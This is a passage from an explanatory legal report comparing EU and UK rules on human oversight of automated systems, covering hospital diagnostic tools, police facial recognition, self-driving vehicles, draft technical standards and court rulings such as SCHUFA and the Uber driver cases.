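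In Leeds, the patient would probably sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. The trust is liable for its employees' negligence and has its own duty of care, which it cannot pass to the software company. Expert witnesses would say whether a competent radiologist should have seen the tumour, and the trust would have to defend its 30-second target. The patient must also prove that the failure caused harm, for instance by showing that earlier treatment would probably have worked better. If the radiologist and trust acted reasonably, the negligence claim fails even though the tool was wrong.

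The patient could then try to sue the software company for a defective product. Clyde & Co explains that British product liability law may cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but does not clearly cover software sold separately. The Law Commission plans to review this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The patient in Lyon would therefore have a clearer claim against the company, although French law would still decide whether the hospital was negligent.

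The AI Act would not itself compensate the Lyon patient, but authorities could ask whether the hospital gave the radiologist the necessary support and whether the company's design allowed effective oversight. If France fines its public hospitals under the Act, the 30-second target could lead to a penalty as well as a claim for damages.

Both cases would depend on records. In Lyon, the tool's logs could be gone before anyone found the cancer, unless French law or the hospital's own policy required keeping them longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use, how clinicians considered its output and why they followed or overrode it. A Leeds hospital that followed this advice might have better evidence than a Lyon hospital that kept only the Act's minimum.

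| Question | Lyon | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the oversight measures? | The company, under Article 14 | The company, because it sells the same product |
| Who must make sure staff can use them? | The hospital, under Article 26 | The hospital, under NHS standards and negligence law |
| Who may have to compensate the patient? | The hospital or the company | Usually the NHS trust, which may recover money from the company |
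| Can a regulator act on poor oversight without a patient's claim? | Yes, under the AI Act, although fines on public hospitals depend on national law | Yes, under device, healthcare and professional rules, but not under an equivalent of Article 26 |

Both hospitals might later ask for the tool to clear low-risk X-rays without a radiologist. Article 14 does not forbid this, but the company would have to design and certify the device for that purpose. NHS Resolution says AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it, "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". Data protection law would probably also restrict both hospitals, because a decision not to investigate a possible cancer can seriously affect the patient. The UK's more permissive rule on automated decisions would not help the Leeds hospital, because X-rays are health data and so fall under the stricter conditions for special category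 data.

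## Police facial recognition and self-driving vehicles

Banks and hospitals have considerable freedom to decide what their human overseers do. The rules on police facial recognition and self-driving vehicles are much more specific and cover details such as how many people must confirm a match and whether a remote operator may drive. The EU and UK both expect a person to check a match before the police act on it, but they are also preparing for vehicles that drive with nobody watching the road.

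### EU limits on live facial recognition

Facial recognition software converts a face into numbers and measures how closely they match those of other faces. Live systems check people passing a camera against a watchlist. Retrospective systems start from a stored image, such as a still from a security camera.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 of the Act generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three narrow exceptions. Where national law also allows it, the police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

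Even then, the police must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a court or an independent authority must also authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

These checks apply to the operation as a whole. A judge who approves a search for an abducted child never sees the faces that the software picks out. An existing rule protects those people by prohibiting any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on a live system's output. Article 14(5) will add a second protection from December 2027.

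### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) covers software that identifies people at a distance, whether live or from stored images, but not systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as passport gates. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

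Suppose the software wrongly matches 20 passers-by a day and each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. With one reviewer, the police would act against two innocent people a day. If two reviewers both had to confirm a match and their mistakes were unrelated, that would fall to one person every five days. In practice, both would be looking at the same blurred image and would often make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller. A second check would also let more wanted people go. If each reviewer rejected 5% of correct matches, two working independently would reject almost 10%.

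The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The police need two reviewers unless a law exempts them, but Article 14 does not define "disproportionate". A government might argue that an officer alone at a remote border post cannot wait for a colleague. At least one person would still have to take part, because the rest of Article 14 would apply, and live police use would also be subject to the rule against relying solely on the output.

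Under this exception, the police might need only one reviewer, even though they can arrest people. A football club that uses facial recognition to keep banned fans out can only turn people away, but it would always need two reviewers, assuming data protection law allowed the system at all. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, advised the UK not to copy the Act. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

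### The officer's check in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the most detailed account of the human's task is in the *Live facial recognition* guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police. Under this guidance, the software gives each comparison a similarity score and generates an alert if the score passes a set threshold. Trained staff then decide whether to act on the alert.

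The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls this step adjudication. An engagement officer, usually near the camera, assesses the alert and decides whether to approach the person. The system's operator helps as needed. They consider anything that might have misled the software, such as glare, a head covering or a face turned downwards. Two people may therefore look at the same alert, but the operator is there to help the officer. Article 14(5) instead requires each person to reach a separate view.

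An officer of at least superintendent rank normally authorises each deployment in writing, but an inspector can do so in an emergency. The police must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the watchlist will be at the location. The authorising officer works for the police, so authorisation is less independent than in the EU. The permitted purposes are also wider. For example, police in Leeds could use live facial recognition to stop people with football banning orders from entering an area, a purpose outside the three EU exceptions that would bind police in Lyon.

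The College illustrates accuracy with a hypothetical system that recognises nine out of ten people on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other passers-by. If 20,000 people walked past, ten of them on the watchlist, the system would produce nine correct alerts and about 20 false ones. The officer's check matters because, even with a false alert rate of 0.1%, about two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong.

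The College describes accuracy as a combination of the software's performance and the human's decision, but neither of its two measures assesses that decision. The recognition rate counts correct alerts, whatever the officer does next. The false alert rate includes both the mistakes that staff dismiss on screen and those they discover only after stopping somebody. A force whose officers dismissed 18 of 20 false alerts on screen would report the same rate as one whose officers dismissed none. The College has separate terms for the two kinds of mistake, so forces could publish them separately and show how often staff catch a false alert before stopping somebody.

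After facial recognition correctly identifies someone, the officer still has to decide what to do. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The outcome for the other 79 depended more on the officer's judgement than on the match.

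### What UK statute requires of the police

The College's guidance is not legislation. The nearest statutory rules are sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018, in force since 5 February 2026, which cover automated decisions in law enforcement. They use the same test of meaningful human involvement as the UK GDPR, but only for decisions with a significant adverse effect.

Section 50B is the most relevant to facial recognition, because biometric data used to identify someone are sensitive data. The police may not use such data to make a significant decision solely by automated means unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. People walking through a shopping street have not given that consent, so a force would need legal authority. Lawyers could argue about whether general police powers are enough.

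If an officer compares the two images, considers the circumstances and decides to stop someone, the decision is not solely automated and these sections impose no further conditions. If officers stop everyone the software flags without looking at the images, the decision probably is solely automated. Even then, section 50B applies only if the stop affects the person seriously enough, and a brief conversation might not. An arrest clearly would, but an officer normally needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to make one.

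The statute therefore gives the police a strong reason to keep a human involved, but it does not directly require a person to check every alert. Nor does it specify how many people must review an alert or what training they need. Ministers could add a two-reviewer rule using the same power they have under the UK GDPR to define meaningful involvement.

When a police force uses its exemption from the usual safeguards, a human review must follow. That review may help someone still on a watchlist, but not someone officers have already stopped in public. The exemption removes only the safeguards, so section 50B's limits on using sensitive data still apply.

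### The planned facial recognition law

The government accepts that the existing rules are a patchwork. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found one force's use of live facial recognition unlawful in the *Bridges* case. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) opened in December 2025, and its outcome was published on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government promises a statute with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies.

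The statute would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence. A new independent watchdog would monitor compliance and could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology. The government also plans independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses such as shops.

The Home Office announcement does not include a statutory duty for an officer to check each match. It mentions such a check only in a supporting quote from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who refers to a police officer making the final decision. The announcement also reports 173 arrests from a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon. The arrests are evidence that the technology helps to find wanted people, but the announcement does not report how many people officers stopped by mistake.

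William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had asked for more in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). He wanted the law to keep police work from becoming "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs", as quoted by The Stack. On 17 November, he welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, and which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code.

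That choice matters for the officer's check. Webster has seen forces use live facial recognition differently, and a code could make their practice more consistent. But ministers can usually revise a code more easily than a statute. The Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote. The Scottish government, by contrast, wants to ensure that police use is lawful before any deployment begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

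### Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain

A driver who uses lane-keeping or adaptive cruise control must still watch the road. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets different rules for vehicles that the government authorises as self-driving. Under section 46, the "user-in-charge" is a person who, while an authorised self-driving feature is on, is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it.

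The user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. If the car jumps a red light while the user is reading a book, the user has not committed the offence. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that responsibility moves to the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer. The regulator can fine that company or order it to fix the problem or offer redress.

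The vehicle may issue a transition demand, which tells the user to take over within a set period. Once that period ends, a user who has not taken over can lose the immunity and again be liable for the driving. The user therefore no longer has to monitor the car, but must stay fit and ready to drive it.

Other vehicles will have no user-in-charge and may travel empty or carry only passengers or freight. Each must have a licensed operator to oversee it, as well as an authorised self-driving entity. The Department for Transport sought views on transition demands and operator licensing in its December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

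Most of this is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. The government has consulted on ten draft safety principles, which aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

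From 7 January 2027, new marketing restrictions will separate self-driving systems from driver assistance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. This is partly an oversight measure, because drivers who wrongly believe that their car drives itself may stop supervising it when they still need to.

### EU approval rules and the AI Act

Vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply to them directly. In the amended Act published by Osborne Clarke, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, so Article 14 can influence those rules. Article 26 is not one of the requirements the Commission must consider, so the new rules could omit its duties on training and support.

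Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles in a defined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. A vehicle may have a remote intervention operator, but that person "shall not drive" it. The operator can, for example:

- switch the driving system on or off
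- ask the vehicle to make a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping safely
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary
- help passengers or change the route

After an emergency stop, the operator can also ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but the system still does the driving. If a shuttle in Lyon stops behind a fallen branch, the operator can approve the shuttle's proposed route around it but cannot steer the shuttle.

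A remote operator is required only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. In that case, the vehicle needs cameras that show the operator its interior and surroundings, and a way for passengers to call for help. Whether or not there is an operator, passengers must be able to request a safe stop. This resembles the stop button in Article 14, except that the passenger using it may have no training.

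The vehicle must record each request to the operator and each response, so investigators could check how long the operator took to answer. This would be much harder to establish for an officer who glances at an alert in the street.

EU approval does not determine who is criminally liable, and member states keep control of traffic rules and the safety of local transport services. Under the regulation, a vehicle with both manual and fully automated modes may switch between them only when it is stationary, which avoids the British problem of a person having to take over at speed. Cars that keep their lane automatically and then hand control back to a driver fall under a separate United Nations regulation.

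The EU has limited fully automated vehicles to small series of 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026 it lifted this limit for automated parking only, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) and the recitals reproduced by Europalov. International rules may bring approval standards closer together. GlobalAutoRegs records that a UN vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June.

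### Why the human's task differs

| Use | What the human does | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, EU | Two people separately confirm each match, unless a law exempts the police | AI Act, from December 2027 |
| Facial recognition, England and Wales | An officer assesses each live alert before approaching anyone | Police guidance, supported by statutory limits on automated decisions |
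| Driverless vehicles, EU | Passengers can request a stop, and any remote operator assists without driving | Vehicle approval rules, plus national traffic law |
| Self-driving vehicles, Great Britain | A user stays ready to take over, or a licensed operator oversees the vehicle | Automated Vehicles Act, once fully in force |

Human oversight of police facial recognition differs from oversight of self-driving vehicles largely because police officers have more time to decide. An officer can usually spend ten seconds comparing two faces, and at worst the delay lets a wanted person walk away. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a remote operator might need to notice a child in the road and react. Requiring that operator to supervise every movement would make them responsible for collisions they could not prevent. A vehicle can also usually reduce the danger by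 stopping, which gives a human time to think.

EU law will go further than British law on facial recognition because its statute will require two reviewers, although member states can exempt the police. British law goes further on vehicles with nobody ready to drive because it always requires a licensed operator, while EU approval rules leave the need for an operator to the manufacturer's design and national law.

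A licensed operator will still need enough staff. Suppose one person supervises 40 driverless taxis in Leeds, and each taxi needs three minutes of help every ten hours. The supervisor would handle four calls an hour, taking 12 minutes in total. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights and all 40 taxis stop at once, the last passenger waits almost two hours for help.

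## Technical standards and official guidance on oversight

Companies that sell AI systems in France and Britain may soon use the same technical standard on human oversight. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, belongs to the European organisations drafting it. The standard will be voluntary in both countries, but in the EU a provider that follows it could gain a legal presumption that its system meets Article 14 of the AI Act, and UK law has no equivalent presumption.

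### How a harmonised standard works

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. For AI, the request went to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the texts. National bodies put each draft out for public comment, called the enquiry stage, and normally vote on the final version. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, citation shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to disprove a system's conformity if it has doubts.

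The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants must enable recruiters to remain aware of automation bias. A standard could turn this duty into a procedure. For example, it might require the provider to give 20 recruiters 100 ranked applications each, including ten deliberate errors, and to redesign the screen if the recruiters miss more than two errors on average. A provider that passed could show the authority its results, and an authority that still thought recruiters trusted the tool too much would have to prove it. Without a standard, the provider has to devise its own test and defend it.

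The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires standards to include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that conventional compliance testing does not suit human oversight well. A laboratory can time how long a stop button takes to halt a machine and expect the same result the next day, but a group of recruiters may catch more errors on one day than on another.

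The request covers the design of high-risk systems and the provider's own procedures, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. An employer that buys a tool built to the standard is therefore not presumed to have trained and supported its recruiters.

Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. A provider can use the standard to organise its compliance work, but it does not cover what an overseer should see and do.

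### What the draft standard on oversight covers

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, and Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité lists it as under development. The Commission's deadline for it was August 2025. BSI published the draft on 30 July 2026 as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

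DIN publishes the contents list for free and sells the draft for €105.20 or more. The list shows the draft's subjects but not the wording of its requirements, so the examples below only illustrate what each subject might involve.

| Subject in the contents list | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Working out how long an operator has to close a valve before a tank overflows |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time intervention | Planning for a fault that does its damage before anyone can react |
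| Overload and conflict | Deciding which of ten simultaneous alarms the operator should answer first |
| Retrospective review | Reading a sample of yesterday's rejected job applications |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Sending an application to a recruiter when the tool is unsure |
| Continuous monitoring | Watching a live display of a town's water supply |
| Testing for automation bias | Counting how many planted errors recruiters catch |

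The topic of reaction time covers when a person must be able to act, which Article 14 leaves open. If a tank overflows 30 seconds after a sensor fails and the operator needs a minute to reach the controls, an override button will not prevent the overflow. The provider would have to slow the process down or add an automatic cut-off. Much will depend on the wording about infeasibility. Strict wording would cover only faults that no operator could stop in time, while loose wording might let a provider call intervention infeasible because it would be too expensive.

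The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None is named for advance approval of each output, although the detailed text may still provide for it. The grouping fits the view that Article 14 requires someone to supervise the system but not to take part in every decision.

Two headings cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Laux and Ruschemeier feared that providers would meet the duty on automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual. Testing would largely address this concern if it were compulsory, but not if it were only recommended. Standards usually use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

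The draft also separates four functions that people often call "override", so a provider that builds only one control could miss the other three. In the ranking tool, a recruiter might disregard a score by deciding from the application alone, or override it by moving a rejected applicant onto the shortlist. To reverse a rejection already sent, the recruiter would also need a way to withdraw the email and reopen the application. When the tool stops, a safe state might hold new applications in a queue so that nobody receives an automatic rejection.

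For remote biometric identification, the draft has headings on technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent. Software could, for instance, withhold a match until two people have each entered an answer without seeing the other's. This would put into practice the Act's requirement that they verify a match "separately".

### Why a standard is unlikely to limit caseloads

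The standard may do much less about the conditions in which overseers work. The European Commission described its checklist for assessing AI standards in a February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. Under the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not an organisation's competence or resources. A standard can therefore require the provider to show recruiters the whole application, but a rule that employers must allow three minutes to read it would fit the checklist badly. Even the draft's heading on the competence of biometric reviewers could raise questions, depending on whom the text addresses.

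Such rules also face opposition from people who want to protect workers. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining. The concern is reasonable, since a technical committee is a poor substitute for negotiation between an employer and a union. But a reviewer's caseload is both a working condition and one of the main influences on the quality of the review. If standards don't cover it, Article 26 and workplace agreements will have to address it.

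The draft can still influence deployers through the provider's instructions. Its section on measures that deployers carry out includes a heading on limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own precautions. Such limits could stop a provider from selling a poor interface and telling employers to compensate with more careful staff.

### How the standard would reach the UK

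BSI says the document is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the draft becomes a European standard, BSI will have to adopt it. The title page of a related draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), refers to the internal rules that members must follow when they give a European standard national status. Those rules also require members to withdraw conflicting national standards. Serbia, which, like the UK, is outside the EU, has already opened a project to adopt an identical text, according to its standards institute (ISS, 2026).

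Adoption would make the text a British Standard, but not law. The presumption of conformity comes from the AI Act and from citation in the Official Journal, neither of which applies in the UK. British ministers can designate a standard to give it a similar status under domestic product law, but the UK has no equivalent of Article 14 for this standard to satisfy.

The standard could still matter in the UK. An employer could require suppliers to follow it, so supplying a tool without a working override would breach the contract. After an accident, an expert witness might cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. British companies that sell to the EU will have a direct reason to use it.

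Some companies may prefer a global text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024) applies the guidance to all types of organisation and the whole life of an AI system. This would include employers and hospitals, which the European draft mostly covers through providers.

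Following international guidance may not satisfy EU law. The Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, because the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of risk. A British company could follow ISO/IEC 42105 in every country where it operates and still need the European standard to be presumed compliant with the Act in France.

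### Official guides from Spain and the EU

Until the standard is ready, providers can turn to official guides. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14, developed from a pilot programme with companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discussed oversight more broadly in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Neither guide is binding, and the EDPS offers no legal interpretation.

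AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each of a high-risk system's actions before it takes effect, even when there are many actions to approve. It advises against leaving people to intervene afterwards, because some harm is hard to undo. Every system should also have a way to deactivate it immediately, and should record both its proposals and the person's final decisions. An auditor could use these records to calculate how often reviewers disagree with the system.

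The preference for prior approval goes further than Article 14 and can be hard to apply, as the Spanish guide's example shows. In that example, a doctor validates each dose that an AI system proposes for a patient's insulin pump. This is manageable if the patient refills the pump once a day, but if the pump adjusted its dose every five minutes, the doctor would have to approve 288 doses a day for each patient. The draft standard's heading on infeasible intervention seems better suited to such a device. AESIA plans to update its guide as the standards develop, so this difference may not last.

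To counter automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs. A doctor, for example, has to spot an unsuitable dose, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a false dose in real use could injure someone. The weakness is that people tend to pay attention when they know they are being tested.

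The EDPS describes a way to test people during real work. Software used in X-ray screening inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they caught the threat. This is safe because the software can identify the fictional threats and correct a mistake at once. A tool that ranks applicants could insert invented ones in the same way, provided it removed them before anyone offered an interview.

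The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions". Article 14 has no direct equivalent of the last condition. For example, an underwriter may have a working override and a complete file, but still reject doubtful applicants because the lender rewards low losses. Training about automation bias would not help, because the underwriter is serving the employer's interests and may not trust the software at all.

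The EDPS also warns against relying on explanations alone. An explanation of a score can help a reviewer find a mistake, but a simple and plausible one can also make a wrong score more convincing. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume the process is automated and design oversight accordingly.

The ICO's draft guidance covers some of the same ground, but only to help organisations decide whether human involvement was meaningful.

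| | AESIA | EDPS | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | High-risk AI systems | Automated decisions, with or without AI | Decisions about people based on their data |
| When a person should act | Usually before each action takes effect | Ideally before the output takes effect | Before the organisation applies the decision |
| Testing reviewers | Deliberate errors in test environments | Deliberate errors during work, plus outside audits | Not among its five criteria |
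| Time for review | No specific measure | Sufficient time for the task | Not among its five criteria |
| Checking only a sample | Not its preferred approach | Acceptable for large volumes, with safeguards | Not enough for meaningful involvement |

All three call for reviewers who understand the system and have the power to change its result. A British company that followed the Spanish guide would probably satisfy most of the ICO's criteria if its reviewers also considered the data behind each decision. It is less certain that a company meeting the ICO's criteria would satisfy the Spanish guide, because the ICO's criteria do not require the company to test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

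In the row on sampling, the EDPS and the ICO differ in purpose more than they disagree. The EDPS accepts that nobody can read every decision in a large welfare system, but warns that sampling often finds errors only after they have done harm. The ICO has to classify each decision separately, so even a good sample cannot make up for the decisions that nobody read.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, and it wants public access to the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a survey of the committee's working groups came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent.

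That survey is weak evidence of balance. The Commission has no official figures, and the membership list it can see shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also cannot show who writes the drafts. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on standards can shape a text far more than a volunteer who joins a monthly call.

The European Trade Union Confederation also has limited formal voting power. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, it described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Votes go through the national standards bodies, and the confederation does not have an expert in each of the 34 member countries.

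The Commission argues that writing standards requires people who know how to build the systems, and that companies are the standards' main users. It says that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers. This is a good argument for including industry, but it does not explain why the public should be unable to find out who else takes part. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

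A temporary measure to speed up standards development adds to the problem. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard that receives a positive result in the enquiry can skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a union that objected in September to its test for automation bias could see the test published unchanged.

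EU governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard that does not meet the law's requirements. The UK government has no such power, although British experts can help draft the standard through BSI. If industry wrote a weakness into the standard, it would affect British buyers too.

### Whether shared standards bring the two regimes together

If BSI adopts the final text, developers in both markets will have the same definitions and design targets. This would be stronger evidence of convergence than similar statements of principle, because engineers can use the text to build a reversal function or run a bias test. But it would mainly be evidence about products, since standards bodies can agree on a text without changing what British law requires. Nobody yet knows how many companies will use it.

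Suppose a provider tests its ranking tool with recruiters who review 20 applications an hour, and they catch 17 of 20 planted errors. Employers in Lyon and Leeds then buy the tool and set a pace of 300 applications an hour, so the test result means very little for them. The provider has still done what the standard required. From December 2027, the French authority could investigate the Lyon employer under Article 26. The Leeds employer could admit that its software makes the decisions, offer the data protection safeguards and keep the same pace.

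## Court rulings and fines

Rulings and fines are the best evidence of what counts as real human involvement in a dispute. Guidance describes how an organisation should review its software's decisions, but in a court case or an investigation the organisation has to show what its reviewers actually did, and the other side has a reason to doubt its account. No ruling yet applies Article 14 of the AI Act, and no court can find a provider in breach of it before December 2027. The main European cases so far are about Article 22 of the GDPR, while the British ones are about the police and other public bodies.

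### When a credit score counts as the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and requested that it delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA had made no decision and Article 22 did not apply to it.

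In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software calculated scores automatically. The score had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when it was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in lending.

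The CJEU wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also confirmed the data protection authorities' view that Article 22 is a prohibition.

The ruling matters beyond banking. Suppose a company sells scores for job applicants, and its clients reject 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 40. The clients' recruiters may be free to disagree with the score, but the company is probably making automated decisions, because nobody there looks at the applicants and the recruiters nearly always follow the score. If the recruiters rejected only 60 of the 100, the answer would be much less clear, since the court set no threshold. The court also did not need to examine how any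 bank's staff reviewed applications, so the ruling gives loan officers little guidance on what a proper review involves.

Authorities and courts have since applied similar reasoning elsewhere. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists an Austrian decision against automated credit indicators and a German order that SCHUFA explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

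### Human reviewers at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked much more closely at human reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court rejected this defence because it found the reviews were only symbolic.

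According to an AI Incident Database account sympathetic to the drivers, Uber made the decisions remotely at an office in Krakow, gave the drivers no opportunity to be heard, and did not make clear what qualifications its reviewers had. According to the same account, the court concluded that the reviewers' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

A remote review can still be meaningful, since a reviewer in Krakow can read a file about a driver in Leeds. But a location record may show only that the driver took a long route, and the driver may be the only one who knows that the police had closed the road. The ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement do not require the reviewer to hear from the affected person first. The finding on qualifications suggests that a company needs evidence of its reviewers' competence before a dispute begins, because a court may not assume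 it.

The Ola case dealt with less visible decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way Ola allocated journeys. One question was whether the score, profile and allocation had a significant enough effect on drivers for Article 22 to apply. If the software offers a driver fewer journeys, the driver may lose as much money as from a week's suspension but is less likely to notice.

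Eurofound adds that the court in the Uber litigation did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The drivers were from Britain and Portugal, so people who worked in the UK were using Dutch courts to enforce their rights.

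### The Dutch fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when a human rights group submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority, the CNIL. The AP took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, places the incidents between 2018 and 2022.

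The AP found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Stanciuc, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, 2026). CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

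These facts are simpler than those in the 2023 case, where Uber had reviewers and the dispute was about what they contributed. The fine therefore shows how seriously a regulator can treat having no reviewer, but it adds little guidance on how good a reviewer must be. It also supports the view that the review must come first. PPC Land quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

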